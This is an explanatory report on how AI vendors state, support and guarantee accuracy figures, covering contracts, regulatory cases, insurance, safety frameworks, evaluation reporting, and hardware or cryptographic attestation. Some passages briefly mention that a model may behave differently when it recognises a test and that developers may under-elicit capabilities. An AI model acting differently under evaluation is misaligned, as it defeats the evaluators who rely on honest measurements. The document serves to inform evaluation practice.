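OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a faster service, sold at a higher price, with a 99.9% uptime commitment for every listed model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI advertises speeds up to 2.5 times faster, which is a best case. It also commits to a minimum speed for that model of more than 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second 99% of the time.

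OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, which describes a service that large customers pay for in advance, defines speed as the median over each five-minute period, so up to half the requests in a period can be slower than the target without the period missing it. Google also uses five-minute medians for its speed minimum, and allows 1% of the periods in a month, or about seven hours, to miss the target.

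The speed minimums cover only older models. OpenAI lists none for its GPT-6 models, and Google's applies only to Gemini 2.5. This may be because a provider needs months of records from live use before it can choose a minimum it is confident of meeting.

A customer may also have trouble checking whether the provider kept its promise. In *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that neither the model's replies nor the usage dashboard showed the speeds needed to check the commitment. An OpenAI employee answered that whether a customer has a speed commitment depends on the type of contract. OpenAI now tells customers that eligible enterprise agreements may provide credits when it misses a speed target. Some buyers may therefore be unable to enforce a published minimum.

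None of these standard terms sets a minimum for the quality of answers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provides outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or error-free. Customers must check whether the outputs suit their purpose and warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. If the support company builds its assistant on Claude, it must give this warning to the same people who read "97% accurate" on its website.

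OpenAI's position is slightly less clear. In the version of its services agreement that the US government approved in April 2026, OpenAI disclaims any guarantee that outputs will be accurate. But the disclaimer is subject to a warranty that its services will conform "in all material respects" with their documentation. The agreement defines documentation to include any such material that OpenAI makes public, so a customer might argue that the warranty covers a published benchmark score. Even if that argument succeeded, the score would be a record of a past test, and a later fall in accuracy would not make it false.

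The May 2025 agreement for ordinary business customers has the same warranty and disclaimer. Under it, OpenAI must notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to leave. Under the government's terms, no material reduction takes effect without the government's consent. It is uncertain whether a drop from 97% to 94% on one company's questions would count as material under either version.

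Both developers accept some legal risk for what their models write by agreeing to defend customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, subject to exceptions. Some of this protection has no cap. A court can decide whether a text infringes a copyright without any prior agreement on a test, but a promise of accuracy needs an agreed measure. The result also depends heavily on what the customer asks and how they have set up the system.

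The support company therefore carries most of the risk if it promises shops 95% accuracy. If the underlying model gets worse, the company owes refunds but probably can't recover them from the developer. Anthropic, for example, excludes lost profits and caps most other liability at the fees from the previous twelve months. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. In OpenAI's agreement, a term in the customer's order form overrides the general terms, so a negotiated accuracy minimum could go there.

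### When sales language becomes a warranty

A seller can also make a binding promise without using the word "guarantee" or intending to give a warranty. Section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, covers express warranties. A seller creates one by stating a fact about the goods, or making a promise about them, that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. A description, a sample or a demonstration model can have the same effect.

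The section excludes statements that are merely the seller's opinion or praise, which lawyers call puffery. "Remarkably helpful" is almost certainly puffery, while "97% accurate" is specific enough to test and so looks much more like a statement of fact. "The March version answered 970 of these 1,000 questions correctly" states a different fact from "97% accurate", and would be false only if the company miscounted or made up the result.

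The shop would still face several obstacles if it sued over the website. A warranty normally covers the condition of goods at delivery, so a fall in accuracy six months later may not breach it unless the seller explicitly promised future performance. Courts also disagree about how far rules for goods apply to software used over the internet, because such software can look more like a service.

The contract may be a bigger problem for the shop. A general disclaimer can't simply cancel an express warranty that contradicts it. But if the contract says that it is the whole agreement and replaces all earlier communications, as OpenAI's does, a court may refuse to consider a figure that appears only on a website. A shop that cares about the 97% figure should ask the company to write it into the contract.

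### Advertising cases over accuracy figures

A regulator can act on a misleading figure even if no customer has a warranty. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did so against Workado, which sold a program for detecting AI-written text. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC explains that the company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of AI-written text. According to the complaint, Workado's model was accurate only on academic writing, while its users mostly submitted marketing material. On non-academic AI-written text, the model was right only about 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

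A figure near 98% might have been defensible for academic writing. The FTC objected that Workado had applied it to other kinds of text without reliable evidence, so the dispute was about the conditions of use.

The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none, on 28 August 2025 according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence and report to the FTC on its compliance. The proposed order was to last 20 years, with some exceptions. These terms do not require Workado to build a detector that is 98% accurate. The announced terms include an email telling customers about the settlement, but no refund.

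The order leaves open how much evidence is enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard for AI performance claims was still developing and would probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

The FTC has since dropped an order against another AI company, Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the agency reopened the case after the Trump administration changed federal AI policy, and concluded that the original complaint did not support a violation. The reversal is probably weak evidence of how the FTC will treat accuracy claims. The Rytr complaint concerned what customers could do with the tool, while the Workado complaint concerned what the company said about its own product. The FTC also finished the Workado case under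 the present administration.

In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over a much more ambitious figure. The company sold software that drafts clinical notes, which at least four major hospitals in the state used. It advertised that the software produced "severe hallucinations", meaning seriously wrong or misleading statements, at a rate of less than 1 in 100,000. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the state attorney general considered the figure "likely inaccurate".

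Such a claim amounts to a minimum of 99.999%, so reviewers would need to check about 300,000 notes in a row without finding a severe error to support it with 95% confidence. They would also need a clear definition of "severe", because a broader one could count many more errors in the same notes.

The settlement covered how Pieces defines and supports its metrics but did not set a maximum error rate. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, Pieces must clearly disclose in its advertising what its metrics mean. Kelley Drye adds that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. Pieces denied wrongdoing to the HIPAA Journal and said it had stated its error rate accurately, but the public still doesn't know the true rate. The agreement lasts five years, although the attorney general can end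 it earlier if Pieces asks.

Even a correct figure like that would allow some serious errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* notes that Pieces had recently announced more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries. At a rate of 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, about 54 of them would contain one.

### Accuracy figures under the EU AI Act

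Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. It requires such a system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life, and it requires the provider to declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, these instructions must also give the accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with any known circumstances that could affect it.

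The declared figure is the "expected" accuracy, which is more than a record of past results but less than a promise. The Act does not set a general minimum such as 95%, and one month of lower accuracy would not necessarily break the law. But a provider that declares 97%, knowing that accuracy falls to 80% on applications in other languages, would have trouble showing that it had met Article 13. Breaches of the high-risk rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The fines go to the state, so a customer who wants money back still needs a contract or another legal claim.

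Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. A buyer should check which date applies before relying on the duties. An assistant that answers questions for online shops would normally fall outside the high-risk rules.

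### Insurance against poor performance

A seller that wants to promise a minimum can pay an insurer to take on part of the risk. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI performance since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla has used the example of a chatbot whose rate of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%.

The insurer first examines the system, its test results and any record from live use, and estimates how likely performance is to fall below various levels. The two sides then agree on a level and a price. The agreed level usually has to be some way below the measured average, because monthly results vary by chance. If the support assistant stays at 97% and a reviewer checks 500 answers a month, there is about a 6% chance that at least one month's result in a year falls below 95%. If the agreed level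 were 96%, the chance would be about 63%, and the insurer would pay out in most years even though the assistant had not changed.

The policy must also specify who measures the result. The seller or its customer usually holds the records from live use, but either may gain from a payout, so the insurer needs a right to check those records. An insurer has a stronger reason than most evaluators to find out whether a figure is too high, because it loses money if it accepts one that is. It has much less reason to care about faults the policy doesn't cover.

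Insurance doesn't prevent bad answers, and a fully insured seller may do less to avoid them. To reduce this risk, insurers often make the policyholder pay the first part of each loss.

### Fixing the criteria before an update

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a different kind of minimum for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs new permission to make a significant change to an authorised device. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned updates. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without seeking permission again.

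The plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, such as retraining the model on images from a new scanner. The second is a protocol for making and testing the changes, including the acceptance criteria the new version must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If an update doesn't meet the criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

The manufacturer fixes the criteria before it sees the results, so it can't lower them to suit a disappointing version. It also has to decide in advance which groups of patients need their own minimum. The support company could similarly set a separate minimum for questions about gift cards. This would have stopped the earlier update, which broke half of the assistant's answers about gift cards but would have passed an overall minimum because it raised the total.

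The manufacturer usually runs these tests itself, so the result depends on its honesty and competence. A version that passes can perform worse in a hospital whose patients differ from those in the test. The plan sets the minimum an update must meet before release, and the manufacturer still has to monitor how the device performs afterwards.

### What AI developers promise about themselves

AI developers publish several documents that readers can mistake for promises about performance. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. If a model breaks a rule in the Spec, its training has fallen short of what OpenAI intended, but the company doesn't owe the user anything as a result.

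A system card mostly reports measurements, though it often turns them into a broader judgement. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, examines how OpenAI rated GPT-4o's ability to persuade people. OpenAI rated the voice version low risk and found that the text version only "marginally" crossed into medium, but the scorecard's overall label was "Medium". Samadi worries that people are likely to repeat the label more widely than the qualification. The label describes what OpenAI concluded from its tests and doesn't promise that the model will stay at that level.

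The commitments in frontier safety frameworks are about the developer's conduct. The developer picks a level of dangerous ability and says what it will do if a model reaches that level. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Samadi describes it, a "high" level of ability requires safeguards before release, and a "critical" level also requires them during development.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, shows how specific such a commitment can be. One threshold is reached when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing it. METR warns that the template's safeguards may not be enough for the risks they are paired with.

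The support company owes a refund if its score falls below 95%, whereas these thresholds require the developer to act if a score is too high. A developer that puts little effort into elicitation may therefore never trigger its own commitment. OpenAI accepts that a single round of testing shows only a lower bound on what a model can do. It also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making an overall judgement of the evidence, so the measure is less definite than in an uptime agreement.

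Developers can also rewrite the commitments. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In the third version, from early 2026, it separated the measures it planned to take itself from more ambitious ones it recommended for the whole industry. It also acknowledged, as Samadi notes, that it could not yet specify exactly which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. The policy instead requires a strong argument that the risk is acceptable.

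Anthropic argued for the change by saying that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. That may be true, and a company that can't specify a test in advance is right to say so. But a promise to pause would also have hurt Anthropic most when competitors were pressing ahead. Anyone who relied on the original wording learned that the company could withdraw it.

California has made such frameworks partly binding. Under SB 53, a law passed in 2025, large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law can hold it only to the current version.

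### The dispute over promising minimums

People who want sellers to promise minimums argue first that a promise gives buyers easier recourse. A shop that gets bad answers needs only the agreed measurement to make a claim, rather than proof that it was misled or that the seller was negligent. Because the seller loses money for each month it misses the minimum, it also has to keep testing after the sale, which a one-off benchmark gives it no reason to do.

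Opponents expect sellers to set the minimum so low that it hardly protects anyone, which is a fair objection to relying on the minimum alone. The support company could promise 90% accuracy for an assistant that scores 97%. Accuracy could then fall to 91%, tripling the number of mistakes, without breaching the promise. A low minimum still protects the shop against a collapse in accuracy, and a buyer who also knows the measured average can see how much of it the seller guarantees.

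A commitment can also change what the company tries to improve. Suppose the assistant correctly answers all 900 easy questions and 70 of 100 hard ones. If the company passes all the hard questions to its staff, and the contract counts only the assistant's answers, its measured accuracy rises from 97% to 100%. Customers may be better off because a person now handles the questions the assistant got wrong, but they may also wait until the next morning for a reply. A second minimum, for the share of questions the assistant resolves itself, would make it harder to raise accuracy this way, but each extra measure adds cost and gives the two sides more to dispute.

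Legal risk could also make companies publish less. If a good result can become a warranty or attract a regulator, the safest course is to advertise "remarkable accuracy" and keep the numbers private. Buyers would then know less than they do now. The Workado and Pieces cases give only limited support to this concern, because in both the regulator objected to broad claims that it thought the evidence did not support, rather than to a careful account of a test. Still, a small company without a lawyer may be unsure of the difference, especially while the standard of evidence remains unsettled.

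The cost of a minimum is harder to avoid, because someone has to pay for the monthly reviews, the refunds and perhaps the insurance. If every seller has to offer a minimum, shops that would rather have a cheaper assistant will pay for it too. The support company could instead charge extra for the 95% guarantee, as chip makers do for a tested limit, so that only shops that think it is worth the cost buy it.

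## How to write a report that separates measurement from promise

A shop can decide whether a guaranteed minimum is worth paying for only if the seller's report shows which numbers are guaranteed. Current guidance covers the reporting of measured results well but includes little about how to report guarantees.

### What current guidance asks for

The most detailed checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report should give the number and type of questions, the grader, the exact version tested, the safeguards that were active, the uncertainty, a comparison with human experts, and what results would have changed its conclusion. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, an independent body can review it and confirm it in the report. STREAM covers how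 well a report describes a test, not whether the test was good.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No report included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a description of the evidence that would have overturned its conclusions. All three researchers helped write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The reports date from spring 2025, and the researchers' impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

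One of their cases shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using a version in which the model picks a single answer. When the test's creators required the model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. They published that recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But the report could have explained that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

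OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) starts with the claim an evaluation is meant to support and matches a harness and evidence to each kind of claim.

| Claim | Harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably use | Tools, effort, cost, and why the set-up fits the claim |
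| One system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses | The shared conditions and their known limitations |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack within a stated budget | The safeguards tested, the method of attack and the effort allowed |

OpenAI's advice to state the claim first is sound for any evaluator, although the company has a stake in how outsiders test its models and asks them to include a run through its own product, Codex.

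The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more practical instructions in its July 2026 best-practice document. Evaluators should keep full logs of the tested model and the judge, along with the version, host, settings and exact code. They should tune prompts on part of the questions, typically 70% to 80%, and report results only from the rest. The document does not cover how to interpret the results.

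Canada's AI safety institute, a member of the same network, covers the interpretation of results in the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. The institute asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the version and the uncertainty. For example, a score of 83 out of 100 should come with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. It also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, which neither STREAM's checklist nor OpenAI's list of details includes.

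None of the four documents asks authors to mark a result as a baseline or a commitment. This is understandable because they are mainly about measuring what models can do, and an outside evaluator can't make promises for a developer. But some of their terms could mislead a buyer. STREAM uses "baseline" to mean a point of comparison, and OpenAI uses "floor" to mean the least demanding set-up it wants evaluators to try.

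The term "lower bound" causes the most confusion. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends calling such a score a lower-bound estimate, which means that the model may be able to do more with more effort, not that it will do at least this well every time.

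### Checking a result without trusting its author

Anyone can re-mark the answers if the company releases the transcripts. Suppose the grader wrongly passed 20 of the support assistant's 970 successful answers. A shop owner who checks 100 of the 970 at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake. Readers can't tell from the transcripts whether the company left out a worse run. Developers may also train on the questions once they are public, which the company can avoid by instead showing the full logs to another evaluator in confidence.

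Having a second laboratory rerun the test is a better defence against invented or selected answers, as long as the company still runs the same version of the system. The two results will rarely match exactly. If the laboratory asks 1,000 new questions of the same kind, the system could answer as few as about 954 correctly without differing significantly, in the statistical sense, from the original 970.

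Someone other than the developer can also hold the test questions. The AAIMES Network post recommends keeping a large part of a test private and comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts. If the model does much better on the public part, its training data probably included those questions. But an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's service has to send the private questions to the developer and rely on the developer's promise not to keep them.

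A plan registered in advance limits what the company or evaluator can choose after seeing the results. For the support assistant, it would fix the number of questions, the marking rules, the number of tries and how errors are treated. The benefit can be large. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which one developer tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. If the 27 had been equally good, the best score would on average have been about two standard deviations too high. Registration doesn't stop a company from running the test privately first, so it works best with questions the company has never seen.

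### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to test a secret model on secret questions. The method relies on hashes, which are short strings computed from files. In practice, nobody can find a different file with the same hash as a given file.

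1. The enclave starts from published software. The chip computes a hash of this software and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
2. The developer and the evaluator check the signature using the hardware maker's public key. They also check that the hash matches the software they expected.
3. The developer encrypts the model and the evaluator encrypts the questions and marking code, so that only the enclave can read them.
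4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result.
5. The enclave signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code, and publishes it in a public log.
6. A customer can later use the model in another enclave, which checks that the hash is the same and signs each reply.

A reader of the log learns that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, without seeing the model or the questions. The last step also connects the score to the product, which an ordinary benchmark report can't do.

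Schnabl and colleagues ran attested evaluations of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on three benchmarks. Their enclave couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU), so the test cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a GPU. They also had to compress the model, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on the MMLU exam, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9%. An attested score therefore applies only to the version that ran in the enclave.

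Newer hardware has removed much of the computing overhead. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first such test of a company's proprietary model on another organisation's secret questions. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with a GPU, using harmful requests that no model had processed before. They put the overhead at less than 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were now the main obstacles.

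The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. Normally the company that runs the computers would have to collude with the hardware maker to break into an enclave, but in this test Google owned the model, ran the computers, and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators also accepted that they couldn't inspect all of Google's code. Security researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, so a reader has to check that the hardware maker has fixed the known faults.

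### Cryptographic proof of a score

With a cryptographic proof, a reader doesn't have to trust a hardware maker. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* how to prove a benchmark score while keeping the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret.

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and converts the model's calculation into a long list of arithmetic conditions.
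2. The model answers the test questions in the usual way.
3. For each answer, the developer computes a proof that weights with the published hash give this answer to this question. The proof does not reveal the weights.
4. The developer publishes the proofs together, so that anyone can check them and count the correct answers. With an additional proof, the developer can reveal only the total.
5. A customer can later ask for a proof that a particular reply came from the same weights.

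Checking such a proof took under three seconds, but producing one took 2,781 seconds for a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, and each proof covered only one token. At that speed, proving one-token answers to 1,000 questions would take 32 days on one machine.

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one GPU and that a reader can check a proof in about 17 seconds. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (Infobae, 2026). Producing the proofs still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model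 normally. FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens at a time and doesn't cover replies that involve random choices.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that can prove a whole reply, including the random choices. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. Proving 1,000 test conversations of that length would therefore cost about $64 and take about 26 hours on one GPU. Unlike FlashProve, the system does not hide the weights well enough for a secret model, so Solberg recommends it for open models.

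Both systems prove the output of a modified model that calculates only with whole numbers. In Solberg's test, the modified version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The modified versions of two other models had exam scores within 1.7 points of the originals' scores. A proved score of 97% may therefore be slightly wrong for customers who use the original model.

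### What a valid attestation or proof leaves open

Neither method fixes a bad test. If the support company asks 1,000 easy questions about delivery times, it can obtain a valid proof of its score, but the score won't measure performance on refund questions. South and colleagues write that such an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) likewise argues that if the marking rules are flawed, attestation proves only that the system applied them consistently.

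A proof of the model's calculation also leaves out much of the system under test. It does not show that the assistant received the right order records, or that a filter passed its reply to the customer unchanged. The proof does not show that the model would behave the same way if it did not recognise the test. The company could prove ten scores and publish only the best, unless every result automatically goes into a public log. The proof of a score will also remain valid if accuracy falls the next month.

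### A report on the support assistant: what was measured

The following example report is invented, and a real one would also name the laboratory and the model. The example includes the basic settings that Reuel and colleagues could not find in developers' records.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test | An outside laboratory chose the questions, ran the test and kept the questions private. |
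| Who graded it | Two of the laboratory's staff marked every answer separately. They disagreed on 18, and a third person decided those. |
| Who paid | We chose the laboratory and paid it a fixed fee. We could point out factual errors in its report but could not block publication. |
| System | Version 3.2, with the same instructions, access to order records and reply filter that shops receive. The underlying model is our supplier's version of 15 January 2026. |
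| Date and conditions | 9 to 13 March 2026. Questions in English, one per conversation, one try each. An error message counted as a wrong answer. |
| Questions | 800 about deliveries and 200 about refunds, drawn at random from those that customers sent to 40 shops in February, in the same proportions. |
| Overall result | 970 of 1,000 correct (97.0%). The 95% lower bound on average accuracy for similar questions is 95.9%. |
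| Result by subject | Deliveries: 792 of 800 (99.0%, lower bound 98.2%). Refunds: 178 of 200 (89.0%, lower bound 84.6%). |
| Known failures | Of the 22 wrong answers about refunds, 13 gave the wrong deadline for sale items and 4 confirmed refunds that did not exist. |
| Privacy | The reviewers found no answer that gave one customer's details to another. |
| What we did not test | Gift cards, other languages, longer conversations, messages with several questions, attempts to trick the assistant, and whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. |
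| How to check | The laboratory registered its plan on 2 March and ran no other test of this version. It will show buyers 50 transcripts and will repeat the test for a fee. |

The results by subject are probably the most useful part for a buyer. A shop whose customers ask mainly about refunds can see that the 97% figure doesn't apply to it. The shop can also use the known failures to decide what to do in the meantime, such as having staff handle questions about sale items.

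The payment entry shows that the laboratory was independent in its method but not fully independent financially. People marked all the answers, which took about 67 hours at two minutes per answer. If a language model had marked them, the report would have to include the model's name, whether it was related to the assistant's model, and its error rate when people checked its marking.

### The same report: what the company promises

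The commitment needs its own heading, so that nobody can mistake the 95.9% for a guarantee. If the company isn't offering one, two sentences are enough:

> We do not promise any minimum accuracy. The results above describe one test of version 3.2, and later versions or other questions may give different results.

The company would still be responsible for the truth of the figures it published. If it wants to promise a minimum level of performance, it has to specify every part of that commitment.

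| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of answers that the reviewer marks correct, under the marking rules used in the March test |
| Threshold | At least 95%, or 475 of 500 answers |
| Conditions | Single questions in English about deliveries and refunds. We exclude gift cards and any answer that was wrong because the shop's own order records were wrong. |
| Version | Version 3.2 and every update we install during the period |
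| Period | Each calendar month from April 2026 to March 2027 |
| Who measures | A reviewer whom both sides accept, and whom we pay, draws 400 delivery answers and 100 refund answers at random from the shop's logs. |
| What follows a breach | We refund the month's fee within 30 days. The shop does not have to make a claim. |

The promise covers updates because the company decides when to install them. If an update could end the promise, the company could escape it at any time.

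The fixed sample of 400 delivery answers and 100 refund answers keeps the same mix as the March test. This suits the company better than it suits shops with many refund questions. If accuracy on deliveries stays at 99%, accuracy on refunds could fall from 89% to 79% before the total drops below 95%. Those shops should ask for a separate minimum for refund accuracy.

### Three misleading sentences

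| Misleading | Better |
|---|---|
| "The assistant is 97% accurate." | "In March 2026, version 3.2 correctly answered 970 of 1,000 English questions about deliveries and refunds." |
| "Independent tests guarantee at least 96% accuracy." | "A laboratory that we chose and paid tested the assistant. From its results, the 95% lower bound on average accuracy for similar questions is 95.9%. We do not guarantee this level." |
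| "The assistant never reveals customers' data." | "In 1,000 test answers, reviewers found none that gave one customer's details to another. The true rate on similar questions could still be as high as 0.3%, and nobody tried to trick the assistant." |

The word "is" in "The assistant is 97% accurate" makes the result of one test sound like a permanent property of the product. A sentence that gives the version, the date and the kind of question tested lets a reader see when the result might no longer apply. Including the number of questions shows how large the test was.

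"Independent tests guarantee at least 96% accuracy" has several faults. A guarantee has to come from the company, not a test. Calling the tests "independent" hides that the company chose and paid the laboratory. The sentence also rounds the minimum up, when it should always be rounded down. Even the better version needs the word "average", since accuracy on refunds was well below 95.9%. If the company does offer the 95% commitment, it should replace the last sentence with a reference to those terms.

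"Never" is a claim about every future answer, but the test showed only that 1,000 answers contained no failures. The 0.3% limit comes from the rule of three and applies only to ordinary questions like those in the test. Someone who deliberately tries to get another customer's address may succeed much more often, and the company would need a separate test to find out.
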